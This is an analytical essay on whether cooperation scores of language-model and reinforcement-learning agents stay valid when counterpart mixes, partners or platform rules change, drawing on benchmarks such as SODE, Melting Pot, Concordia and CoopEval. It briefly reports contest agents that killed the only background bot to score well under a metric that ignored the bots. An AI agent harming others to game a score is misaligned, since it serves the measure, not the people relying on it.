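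*SODE* avoids this problem by giving every model the same programmed opponents, which choose each move with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous round. The strongest extortionate opponent defects first, never cooperates after the model has defected, and cooperates only 54% to 69% of the time after the model has cooperated. The most generous one cooperates first, always cooperates after the model has cooperated, and cooperates 18% to 36% of the time after the model has defected. The benchmark subtracts a model's cooperation rate with two extortionate opponents from its rate with two generous ones, in 30-round matches. If these are the only two types, the size of this difference is the range of the response profile. The last column uses this range to estimate the effect of a 30-point shift from generous to extortionate partners.

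| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Change after a 30-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | −16 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | −10 points |
| gemma-3-12b-it | +0.07 | −2 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | −1 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 | +4 points |

These figures support P4 more directly than the previous table does. Under the same shift, Qwen3-8B would lose about 20 points relative to Llama, which cooperates slightly more with opponents that exploit it. The models are small and open-weight, though, so the exact figures may not apply to the models that most firms deploy.

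A flat profile makes a score last longer, but it is not always good. Olmo's score would barely change if extortionate partners became common, because Olmo hardly distinguishes them from generous ones. When the researchers reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the best total, the difference between its cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The reminder made Qwen cooperate more steadily with generous partners, while its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed quickly either way. The larger difference also made Qwen's average score more sensitive to the mix of partners.

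### Starting populations and the strategies that take over

The mix can also change because some strategies earn more than others, and which ones earn more depends on the starting mix. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated an experiment from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which had used two older models. Both studies simulate a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Twelve players, each with one of the three attitudes, all play each other. The simulation then replaces a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, and players with more points are more likely to be copied. This repeats until only one attitude is left.

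If no attitude had an advantage, the chance that one took over would equal its starting share of the population. A result below this baseline, or prior, means the attitude was at a disadvantage. Zúñiga Bolívar used four starting populations, with 500 runs for each of twelve combinations of model and prompt style. In half of the populations, every move had a 10% chance of being reversed, to represent mistakes and miscommunication.

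| Starting population | Prior for an aggressive takeover | Observed range | Combinations above the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, no noise | 33% | 2–27% | 0 of 12 |
| Equal thirds, noise | 33% | 14–40% | 3 of 12 |
| Two-thirds aggressive, no noise | 67% | 12–65% | 0 of 12 |
| Two-thirds aggressive, noise | 67% | 52–77% | 3 of 12 |

Without noise, the aggressive strategies were at a disadvantage even when they started as the majority. In the balanced population, cooperative strategies took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral ones narrowly did so in the other two. Noise removed much of the aggressive strategies' disadvantage. For the last row, the article's text lists only two combinations above the 67% prior, but its table includes a third at 70%, which is within sampling error of the prior.

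A rise in aggressive counterparts might therefore partly reverse where mistakes are rare but persist where they are common. The simulation cannot show how quickly this would happen on a real platform, where operators do not copy strategies in strict proportion to what those strategies earn.

Willis and colleagues explain how an aggressive majority can sustain itself. With their standard prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 1.81 points a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies scored 1.55 against aggressive ones. Against cooperative strategies, the aggressive ones scored 2.09 and the cooperative ones 3.00. Cooperative strategies therefore scored higher in a mostly cooperative population, and aggressive strategies scored higher in a mostly aggressive one. When two-thirds of the players started out aggressive, 66% of the runs ended with only aggressive players, almost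 exactly their starting share.

Comparing the two studies also shows how a test in one population can miss a difference between agents. When runs started from equal thirds without noise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies ended in an aggressive takeover in 4% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 2%, both with the standard prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from this close match that the underlying disposition is stable across generations of Anthropic's models. But when runs started from an aggressive majority without noise, the figure was 36% for the older model and 12% for the newer one. Adding noise reversed the order, with 41% for the older model and 60% for the newer one.

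These gaps are too large to be sampling error, even though Willis and colleagues ran only 100 simulations per condition. The models may not be the only cause, because Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o convert all strategies into code, while Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's own model do it. Even so, the balanced population was a poor basis for concluding that nothing had changed.

### Reweighting an old response profile

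An operator who has kept an agent's response profile does not have to repeat the test when the mix changes. Putting the new shares into the old average gives an updated forecast:

$$\hat{B}_i(t) = \sum_j p_t(j)\, r_i(j,c_0)$$

For Y with 40% cooperative partners, this is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44, which matches the table. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) gives the general version for any binary outcome. Under covariate shift, the new frequency of the outcome is the average of the old conditional probabilities over the new inputs.

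Operators can use the same method to replace weights that a benchmark's designers chose. Tewolde and colleagues report each model's average payoff across all match-ups, and they note that this assumes every tested model is equally common in the population. An operator with the results for each match-up could instead weight them by each model's share of the agents on its own platform.

Reweighting requires that the setting stay the same and that the test include every type the agent later meets. The types must also be narrow enough that the agent treats their members similarly, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the type "exploiters" includes mild ones, with which an agent cooperates 50% of the time, and severe ones, with which it cooperates 10% of the time. If the test used equal numbers of each, the profile lists 30% for exploiters. If severe exploiters later make up three quarters of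 the type, the true figure is 20%, but reweighting will still use 30%. To an operator who cannot tell mild exploiters from severe ones, the error looks like concept shift.

Tasche proves that merging inputs is safe under every new mix only if the finer distinction adds nothing to the prediction. For a response profile, this means the agent must treat the merged types alike. In one of Tasche's examples, the input is a single number, and the outcome becomes more likely as the number rises. Reducing the number to "above" or "below" any threshold gives a wrong estimate for the new population.

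How finely a tester should divide counterparts into types therefore depends on the agent being scored. The tester could treat cooperative partners and exploiters as one type for agent X, but not for agent Y.

The feature used to define the types also matters. In *SODE*'s long matches, the two instruction-tuned models (gemma and Llama) cooperated about equally with generous and extortionate opponents, with an average difference of −0.03. But in single-round games that showed the opponent's reputation score, they cooperated 37 points more with high-reputation opponents than low-reputation ones. A tester who grouped opponents only by strategy would conclude that these models have flat profiles. If the average reputation on a platform then fell, the models might cooperate less, which the old profile would not predict.

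The entries for rare types may also be too imprecise when those types are given more weight. Suppose the testers of agent Z played 200 single-round games at the 90:10 mix, so that only 20 were against exploiters. Z's score then has a standard error of 2.9 points. The forecast for 40% cooperative partners has a standard error of 6.7 points, because those 20 games determine 60% of it. With 100 games against each type, the forecast's standard error would have been 3.3 points. Testers who expect to reweight should therefore include rare types more often than they occur in the current population.

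Operators also have to estimate the new shares, which is difficult when counterparts do not reveal what they are. The limit derived above applies to these estimates too. If the estimated and true populations are 0.1 apart, the forecast for Y can be wrong by up to 8.5 points, while the forecast for X is unaffected.

Finally, reweighting assumes that the agent's treatment of one type does not depend on how common the others are. *SODE*'s group experiment gives some reason to doubt this. It compared groups of five copies of a model with no special instructions to groups in which two of the five were told to cooperate persistently. In the mixed groups, the three ordinary copies cooperated 14 points more for Qwen3-8B and 12 points more for the DeepSeek model. Their cooperation changed by less than a point for Olmo, and fell by 9 points for gemma and nearly 12 for Llama.

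Before each match, the copies saw anonymous counts of the moves in earlier matches. An ordinary copy could therefore have changed how it treated everyone, and a profile with a separate entry for each type can't represent that change. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of meeting more cooperative partners. An operator could check for it by measuring the same profile entry in two populations with different mixes.

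### Agents that contribute a fixed share

The main objection to P1 is that many agents may cooperate out of habit, whatever the circumstances. If so, their response profiles are flat and the mix does not matter. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* offers some support for this objection, since Gemma and Falcon cooperated in more than 87% of decisions with both fixed and shuffled partners. But the researchers changed how they paired the players, not what type of partner each model met.

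Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested the objection more thoroughly, with five models and 3,950 games. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability, called the risk. Each player's fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes their fair share, each player keeps 20 units for certain, whereas if no one contributes, each keeps 40 units only if the catastrophe does not happen. Contributing therefore raises the group's average payoff only if the risk is above one half.

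When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models contributed close to 20 units each at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more than needed. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always identified which choice had the higher average payoff at each risk, but they contributed about the same regardless.

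The habit did depend on the models' instructions. At zero risk, Claude Haiku contributed 18.0 units under a neutrally worded prompt but 0.3 units when the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered. At higher risks, the added sentence barely changed its contributions.

The results so far concern risk, which is part of the setting. To study how a model responds to its partners, Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners, all of the same type, in 1,000 of the games. The table gives the average number of units the model contributed over the whole game. It leaves out a fourth type, which copied the group, because the model contributed almost the same amount with these partners as with partners who always gave 2.

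| Model | With copies of itself | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounts for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with the three types shown. Risk, including any effect that depends on the partner, accounts for at most 5%. These four models' contributions change little with risk but substantially with the type of partner, so the study supports P1 in this game despite its title. A test with only copies of the same model would not have shown this. The four models' contributions differed by at most 2.5 units in that condition and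 by as much as 22 units with partners who gave nothing.

The table also shows a real change in ranking, with identical partners for every model. Qwen contributes the least of the five with fair-share partners and the second most with partners who give nothing, while Claude Haiku drops from second to last. If both models played some games with partners who give nothing and the rest with fair-share partners, Qwen would contribute more than Haiku once the first type exceeded about 12% of games. This calculation assumes that each game has only one type of partner, as in the experiment. When partners give nothing, a high contribution is not useful cooperation, because the group cannot reach the target and every unit is lost.

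An operator could not have predicted these profiles from the payoffs. When partners always gave 0 or always gave 4, the most profitable choice was to contribute nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games. Qwen contributed more to a pool that it could not fill than to one that it could. If agents respond to partners in ways that the agents' incentives do not explain, testers have to measure each entry of the profile.

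The objection does hold for Grok. The type of partner explains only 3% of the variation in its contributions, while its first move explains 74%. Its average stayed between 29.9 and 32.9 units. Grok opened with 4 units in about half of its games and with 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that choice. A forecast of its average would stay accurate if its partners changed, but would often be far off for a single game.

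Gemini Flash-Lite follows a different kind of fixed rule. It gives about 2 units a round and stops once further contributions cannot affect the outcome. Its total contribution varies with its partners because the outcome is settled early in some games, but an operator who knows the rule can still predict what it will do.

The success of an agent's group is harder to predict than the agent's own contribution. Six copies of Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, but they contributed no more than was needed. When Qwen took one of the six seats, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. When a group entered the last round needing a fair share from every member, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Flash-Lite. Groups of Claude Haiku, which contributed slightly more than necessary, could still reach the target with Qwen as a member. Huynh and colleagues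 calculate that 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen would have reached the target if Qwen's zeros in the last round had been 2 units and every other move had stayed the same. An operator who relied on Flash-Lite's results with its own copies would have been right about what it contributed alongside Qwen but wrong about the outcome in 19 of the 30 games.

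## When counterparts arrive that no test included

Reweighting cannot update the forecast when a new type of counterpart arrives, because the response profile has no entry for it. An operator who knows the new type's share of interactions can still calculate how far off the forecast could be.

### How far off the forecast can be

Suppose that an unseen type makes up 30% of an agent's interactions and that the agent cooperates 80% of the time with everyone else. The known types contribute 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 to its overall rate. The unseen type adds nothing if the agent never cooperates with it and 0.30 if the agent always does. The overall rate can therefore lie anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. For an unseen share $u$ and a rate $r$ with known types, in an unchanged setting,

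$$(1-u)\,r \;\le\; B \;\le\; (1-u)\,r + u$$

The range is always as wide as the unseen share, so another thousand games against the old types would make $r$ more precise but would not narrow the range. When an agent's score is high, most of the range lies below it. Here the true rate could be 24 points below 0.80 but only 6 points above.

The ranking can change at a smaller share $u$ of interactions with the unseen type. If two agents' cooperation rates with known types differ by $d$, the leader keeps an advantage of $(1-u)d$ from those types and can lose at most $u$ on the unseen one. The agents can therefore change places once $u$ exceeds $d/(1+d)$. For a gap of 10 points, that is about 9% of interactions.

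An operator could narrow the range by assuming that the agent's cooperation rate with the newcomers will fall between its lowest and highest rates with known types. If those rates were 0.60 and 0.90, the overall rate would lie between 0.74 and 0.83. But the assumption can fail, as the shared-pool game described earlier shows. Qwen contributed most with partners who gave nothing, so a tester who had left those partners out would have set the upper limit more than 9 units too low.

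Playing a hundred single-round games against the new type would give the missing entry to within about 10 points and the overall rate to within about 3. However, testers often have no access to the new type, for example because it runs on a private model or one that hasn't been released. They then have to use other unfamiliar partners as stand-ins.

### Testing with held-out partners

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, was built around such stand-ins. It tests agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out the procedure:

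1. The designers build a *substrate*, which is the physical part of a simulated world: its map, its objects and its rules. Developers can train their agents in it as much as they like.
2. Developers train a *focal population*, the group of agents under test. Its members usually learn by playing with each other.
3. The designers separately create a *background population* of bots, which the focal population never meets in training. They decide how a bot should behave (for example, that it should clean a shared river only when others are cleaning), train it with rewards for that behaviour, and reject it if it behaves differently in 10 to 30 trial episodes.
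4. The designers combine a substrate with a background population to make a *scenario*, and fill the player slots from both populations. The scenario is in *resident mode* if focal agents are the majority and in *visitor mode* if bots are.
5. They calculate the *focal per-capita return*, the average total reward of the focal players.

With $m$ focal players among $N$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, the last step is

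$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Because the bots' rewards are left out, this number measures an outcome for the focal agents and not how often they cooperate.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster the more there are of the same colour, so the group gains by settling on one. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 point for any other. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that mostly plant green, and the focal players have to go along with green. In another, the bots mostly plant red, which suits the focal players. The game is equally familiar to them in both scenarios, so the scenarios test how they respond to the bots.

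The mode determines the share of unseen counterparts. In these visitor scenarios, 12 of each focal player's 15 co-players are bots, or 80%. In a resident scenario of the same game, 14 focal players meet 2 bots, so only 13% of each focal player's co-players are unfamiliar. Leibo and colleagues include both modes because a developer may not know which will apply. Their example is a maker of self-driving cars, whose cars could be rare on the roads or become the majority.

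The 2021 results, from about 85 scenarios, showed that success with familiar partners may not carry over. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents for their own reward and *prosocial* versions for the group's average reward. In two of the games, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but performed closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only how to cooperate with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them, and a developer could not have seen this weakness in their training results.

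By 2022 the suite had more than 250 scenarios, and the ranking of the three main algorithms had changed. V-MPO had come first in 2021 and A3C last, but in 2022 A3C, renamed ACB, came first. The agents had changed along with the scenarios, so this comparison cannot isolate the new partners' effect on the ranking or establish that the ranking lost validity. Agapiou and colleagues think that ACB gained most from a component that V-MPO already had in 2021.

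They also warn that a high score need not mean cooperation. The suite rescales returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a game called Coins, an agent that moved at random did so badly that all the trained agents appeared strong, although none had learned to cooperate.

### What the contests rewarded

Researchers have since used held-out partners in two public contests. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, held in 2023 with four substrates and 51 held-out scenarios. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, 8 beat the best published baseline. The winner wrote fixed rules for each substrate rather than training its agents. Some of these rules distinguished focal players from background players.

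High-scoring teams often left the bots with poor returns. In one episode, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. The focal per-capita return leaves out the bots' rewards, so it does not penalise this. An agent could therefore score well among strangers without cooperating with them. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of welfare in future, including the effect on the background population, which Leibo and colleagues had already proposed as a secondary measure.

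Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed this contest to find out where the top entries got their points. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and modelled an entry's expected score in scenario $i$ as

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \big[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\big]$$

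Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet that demand, and $\rho$ is its base chance of success when a demand is absent. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did well where the scenarios did not demand cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. General competence would also raise the base chance, and the estimates for individual abilities are uncertain because some of the demands occur in only a few scenarios. Still, a buyer who took the contest ranking as a ranking of cooperativeness would probably have chosen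 badly.

The analysis also tested whether these ability profiles predict new results, and for most entries they did better than a simple average. However, the new results were mostly further episodes with partners the model already had data on, so this was not a test with new partners. The data for a typical entry had 816 rows, 16 from each scenario, and the researchers used 653 of them to fit the model. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, the split did not keep all the rows from each scenario together.

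The second contest, Concordia, tested language-model agents in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five text-based substrates, in which agents haggle over fruit, decide whether to strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, choose a pub with friends or play social dilemmas on a reality show. All agents ran on Gemma 2, a small open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and the 25 teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts.

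The average score on 14 held-out scenarios was 0.426, where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 the maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, an earlier note from the organisers, reports that 15 entries beat the highest baseline, but it apparently counts any improvement, whether or not it was significant. Each time a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, that requirement lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 points.

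Several entrants reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. New partners may have contributed to the drop, but the evaluation also changed the time and place of the stories and the number of players. The best agents then played each other in a final round. This round was closer to commerce between firms because different teams had built the agents. But every agent used the same model, so the contest could not show how an agent would treat partners that used a newer one.

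### Partners that nobody has built yet

A held-out partner is new to the focal agent, but it already exists at the time of the test. To predict how the agent will behave with partners that nobody has built yet, a tester must also assume that those partners will resemble new draws from the same source as the held-out ones. Statisticians call such draws exchangeable, because any partner from next year could equally well have appeared in this year's test.

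If the premise holds, held-out partners are very informative. Suppose that the agent in the first example also played 16 held-out types and cooperated with them 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points between types. The forecast for its overall rate is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77. If the unseen 30% consists of many small types, the forecast has a standard error of about 2 points. If it is a single type, the standard error is about 8 points, because that type may be unusual. The single-type case may be more realistic, since a few models receive most of the traffic on the platforms described earlier.

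More games against the same 16 types would barely improve this forecast, so the tester needs more types. Under the same premise, the chance that the next type will receive less cooperation than any of the 16 did is 1 in 17, or about 6%. If the tester had used 99 types, it would be 1%.

The Melting Pot contest's designers made the bots with the same processes as before and built the held-out scenarios to resemble the public ones. Trivedi and colleagues later suspected that the two sets were more similar than they had expected. The teams also had ten days to adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios. Success in this contest is therefore evidence of how an agent will perform with more bots of the same kind.

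The process that produces new language models changes as developers adopt new data and training methods. A tester who held out models from GPT-4o's generation, for example, might have had no partner that defects as consistently as GPT-5.2. Leibo and colleagues add a related limit, which is that focal agents can do well in a test scenario only if their training explored behaviour similar to that of the background population. An agent can therefore pass a test with strangers because they behave in familiar ways, and fail with later strangers that do not.

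One reply is that the focal agent responds to what a counterpart does, however new that counterpart is. In an anonymous prisoner's dilemma, the agent can't distinguish a new model that always defects from a one-line program that does the same. A strategy that looks back only one round and never chooses at random consists of a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. There are therefore only 32 such strategies, and a tester could run them all.

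This works for simple games between anonymous players. It is much less convincing when counterparts write free text, because nobody can list all the ways to persuade or mislead. It also fails if the focal agent responds to information about who its counterpart is, as models did when they received a signal of how similar the other player was to them.

Testers could check the premise directly by forecasting an agent's behaviour from its play with partners released before a certain date, then comparing the forecast with its behaviour towards partners released later. Neither contest did this. Leibo and colleagues propose adding newer agents to Melting Pot's background populations over time. That would keep the test current, but an agent's old score would still describe its play with the old partners.

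### More diverse and hostile partners

A tester who doubts that future partners will resemble today's can include many more kinds of partner, some of them deliberately difficult. The test then gives a range of cooperation rates instead of a single forecast. Newcomers no longer have to arrive in the same proportions as the test partners, as long as the agent's cooperation rate with them falls within that range. If the agent cooperates at least 40% of the time with even the least favourable partner that a search finds, the lowest possible overall rate in the first example rises from 0.56 to 0.68, provided that the search has not missed a worse partner.

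Two lines of research show how hard it is to cover the range of partners an agent may meet. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of building one agent that can work with teammates it has never met. In *zero-shot coordination*, agents trained by different developers must work together without practice. Researchers in both fields often train agents with a diverse set of partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, observe that this often fails to produce reliable coordination with unseen partners. Their method blocks some of the states that a game can reach, which creates many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to a wide range of partners that play badly. They report better coordination than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and strong results with human partners.

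Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* that the usual tests are too narrow. Work on ad hoc teamwork tends to change the teammates but keep the task, while work on transferring teams to new tasks tends to keep the teammates. Their tests change the task, the teammates and the opponents. Their agent stores examples of how other agents behaved and retrieves relevant ones during play to adjust its policy. It did better than earlier methods in a cooking game, StarCraft battles and Melting Pot.

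These results make it more plausible that developers can prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, but they do not keep an existing score valid for longer. Training with more partners changes the focal agent, so it needs a new score. An agent that adjusts its policy to each partner may also earn steadier returns while its cooperation rate varies more. Forecasts of that rate could therefore become less reliable as the agent gets better at handling unfamiliar partners.

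Language models can have trouble coordinating even when their partners are not unusual. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested agents in very simple environments, each designed to isolate one coordination problem, with only general-purpose code around the model. Frontier models still struggled to coordinate with independently developed agents. Hayler and colleagues attribute this largely to a limited understanding of the problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes. The models also made poor use of the meanings of words, which could have helped both sides settle on the same choice.

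More varied test partners would expose this weakness but not remove it, because it lies in the focal agent's own reasoning. It also differs from defection, since the agents in a coordination problem have the same goal.

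## When platform rules and norms change

An agent can keep meeting the same counterparts and still start to treat them differently. Suppose that agents on a marketplace know nothing about each other until the platform starts publishing every agent's record. The agents are the same, but those that cheat may now lose future deals. This is the effect of a new setting, which is the second sum in the formula for later behaviour. It looks like concept shift to an operator whose log lists only counterpart types.

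Reweighting cannot correct the forecast, because every entry in the response profile comes from the old setting. The error can also be larger than with a new type of counterpart, which affects only its own share of interactions. If a new rule covers every deal, an agent with a score of 0.80 might cooperate in all of its deals or in none.

### Rules, norms and framings

A *rule* sets what agents can do, what they know and what they earn, and the platform enforces it. Rules determine whether the same agents meet again and whether they can see each other's records or sign binding contracts. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how agents should act, which the agents themselves enforce, for example by complaining or refusing to deal. A *framing* is the wording used to describe a choice to an agent. Changing the wording does not change the rules or payoffs.

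Rules, norms and framing can each change without the others. A platform can change its rules to publish records of past acts while its agents still share no norm about which acts should count against a counterpart. Framing is harder to isolate with language models because they also receive their goals as text. In the shared-pool game, for example, the added sentence that nearly ended Claude Haiku's contributions at zero risk may have changed the model's goal as well as the framing.

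### The same models under six sets of rules

The most direct evidence on rules comes from *CoopEval*, because Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the games fixed and changed only the rules. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. They played four dilemmas:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
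- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense;
- a trust game, in which one player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.

Every prompt included an instruction for the model to maximise its own total points. The prompts used neutral labels instead of words such as "cooperate", which kept the framing nearly constant. Each combination of rules, game and players ran three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

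In the baseline, the models played once and had no further options. The other five conditions each added a mechanism that could make cooperation profitable. Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round. A simple version showed the new partner's recent rounds, and an extended version also showed the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, their partners, and so on. Under *mediation*, each model proposed a plan for a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to let the winning mediator move on its behalf. *Contracts* worked the same way, except that the models proposed payments between players that depended on their moves.

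The prisoner's dilemma shows how such mechanisms work. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point. If the other player responds by defecting from then on, the first player gets 1 point instead of 2 in each later round. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, there will be four later rounds on average, so defecting gains 1 point and loses about 4. A contract can remove the temptation to defect even in a single round. If each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other, a cooperator ends with 2 points and a defector with 1, whatever the other player does. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation among players who care only about their own points. Where the game has several rounds, the proof requires a high enough chance that it continues. They prove a weaker version for simple reputation.

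The mechanisms differed widely in practice. The payoffs below are averaged over the four games, on the same scale as before, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation.

| Rules | Average payoff, four games | Cooperation rate implied in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 10% |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 77% |
| Simple reputation | 0.321 | 41% |
| Extended reputation | 0.227 | 36% |
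| Mediation | 0.695 | 83% |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 84% |

Moving the same six models from one-shot play to contracts raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about 74 points. The largest shift in model traffic described earlier would have changed cooperation by only about 24 points, even for agent Y, which has a very uneven response profile.

### Payoffs and cooperation rates

The last column needs a calculation, because a payoff is not a cooperation rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If a player cooperates at rate $c_{own}$ and its co-players cooperate with it at rate $c_{other}$, its payoff on the 0-to-1 scale is

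$$u = 2\,c_{other} - c_{own}$$

Averaged over all players, the two rates are equal, since every act of cooperation has one giver and one receiver. The average payoff is then the average cooperation rate. Payments under a contract cancel out in the average, so the result holds there too. (For mediation, the rate counts the mediator's move as the move of the agent that delegated.)

An operator who reads payoffs as cooperation scores can rank the most cooperative model last. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that still cooperated about half the time in most games, though it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Its payoff across the four games was the lowest, at −0.13, which is worse than universal defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoff was −0.28 and the average co-player cooperated 10% of the time, so the formula implies that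 GPT-4o cooperated in roughly 47% of its decisions.

Under contracts, the Gemini model without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, above the 1 it would have received if everyone had cooperated, because other players' payments added to its income. Claude averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The baseline shows only how models behave when told to maximise their own points. A model that defects under that instruction may cooperate under a neutral prompt, as Claude Haiku did in the shared-pool game. This is less of a problem for the comparison between mechanisms, because all six conditions used the same instruction.

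Small changes within one mechanism can also affect cooperation, and an operator may not be able to predict whether they will raise or lower it. When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of another round from 70% to 80% and then 90%, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under simple reputation fell from 54% to 41% and then 32%. In theory, it should have risen, because a longer future makes a good record more valuable. Some of the drop may be random variation. Under repetition, cooperation was 77% at the standard settings and rose to between 84% and 86% whether they raised or lowered either the chance of continuing or the number of visible rounds, so differences of less than ten points probably mean little.

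Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the benchmark compares particular implementations, and that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank in a different order. The article proposes a "mechanism card" that would document an implementation, its guarantees and its measured failures. A tester could attach the same information to a cooperation score, so that buyers know which rules the agent was tested under.

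### Changes in the ranking of models

The results for individual games include each model's payoff, so they allow a partial check on whether the ranking stays the same when the rules change. The table shows where GPT-4o's payoff ranked among the six models.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Simple reputation | Extended reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6th | 5th | 1st | 1st | 6th | 6th |
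| Public goods | 6th | 6th | 2nd | 2nd | 6th | 5th |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6th | 6th | 6th | 6th | 6th | 6th |
| Trust game | joint 4th | 6th | 6th | 5th | 6th | 5th |

The other models also changed rank. The rank correlation of the six payoffs between simple reputation and mediation was −0.43 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.54 in the public goods game, but 0.37 in the trust game and 0.83 in the traveler's dilemma. The payoff ranking under one set of rules was therefore a poor predictor of the ranking under the other in the first two games, but a good one in the traveler's dilemma.

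With six models, such correlations are very imprecise, and the reputation rankings are unstable even when the mechanism stays the same. Under extended reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, the Gemini model without reasoning came first when players saw two past rounds, last when they saw three and first again when they saw four. A longer record is unlikely to help, then hurt, then help again, so much of this change in rank is probably variation between runs. An early defection may stay in the records and affect many later rounds, which would make runs differ more.

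GPT-4o's behaviour is better evidence of a change in ranking, although the change doesn't show in its payoff, which was at or near the bottom both without a mechanism and under mediation. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the six models and lost points by cooperating with defectors. Under mediation, where delegating was the way to cooperate, it was one of the least cooperative. It and Qwen did not delegate consistently, while the newer models mostly did.

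GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests a single cause. It sometimes identified the best move correctly, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random makes a model look generous in games where defection scores better and unreliable in games where cooperation does. If this explains most of GPT-4o's behaviour, a cooperation score from one-shot games would have measured its inconsistency, and introducing mediators to a platform would have reversed the ranking.

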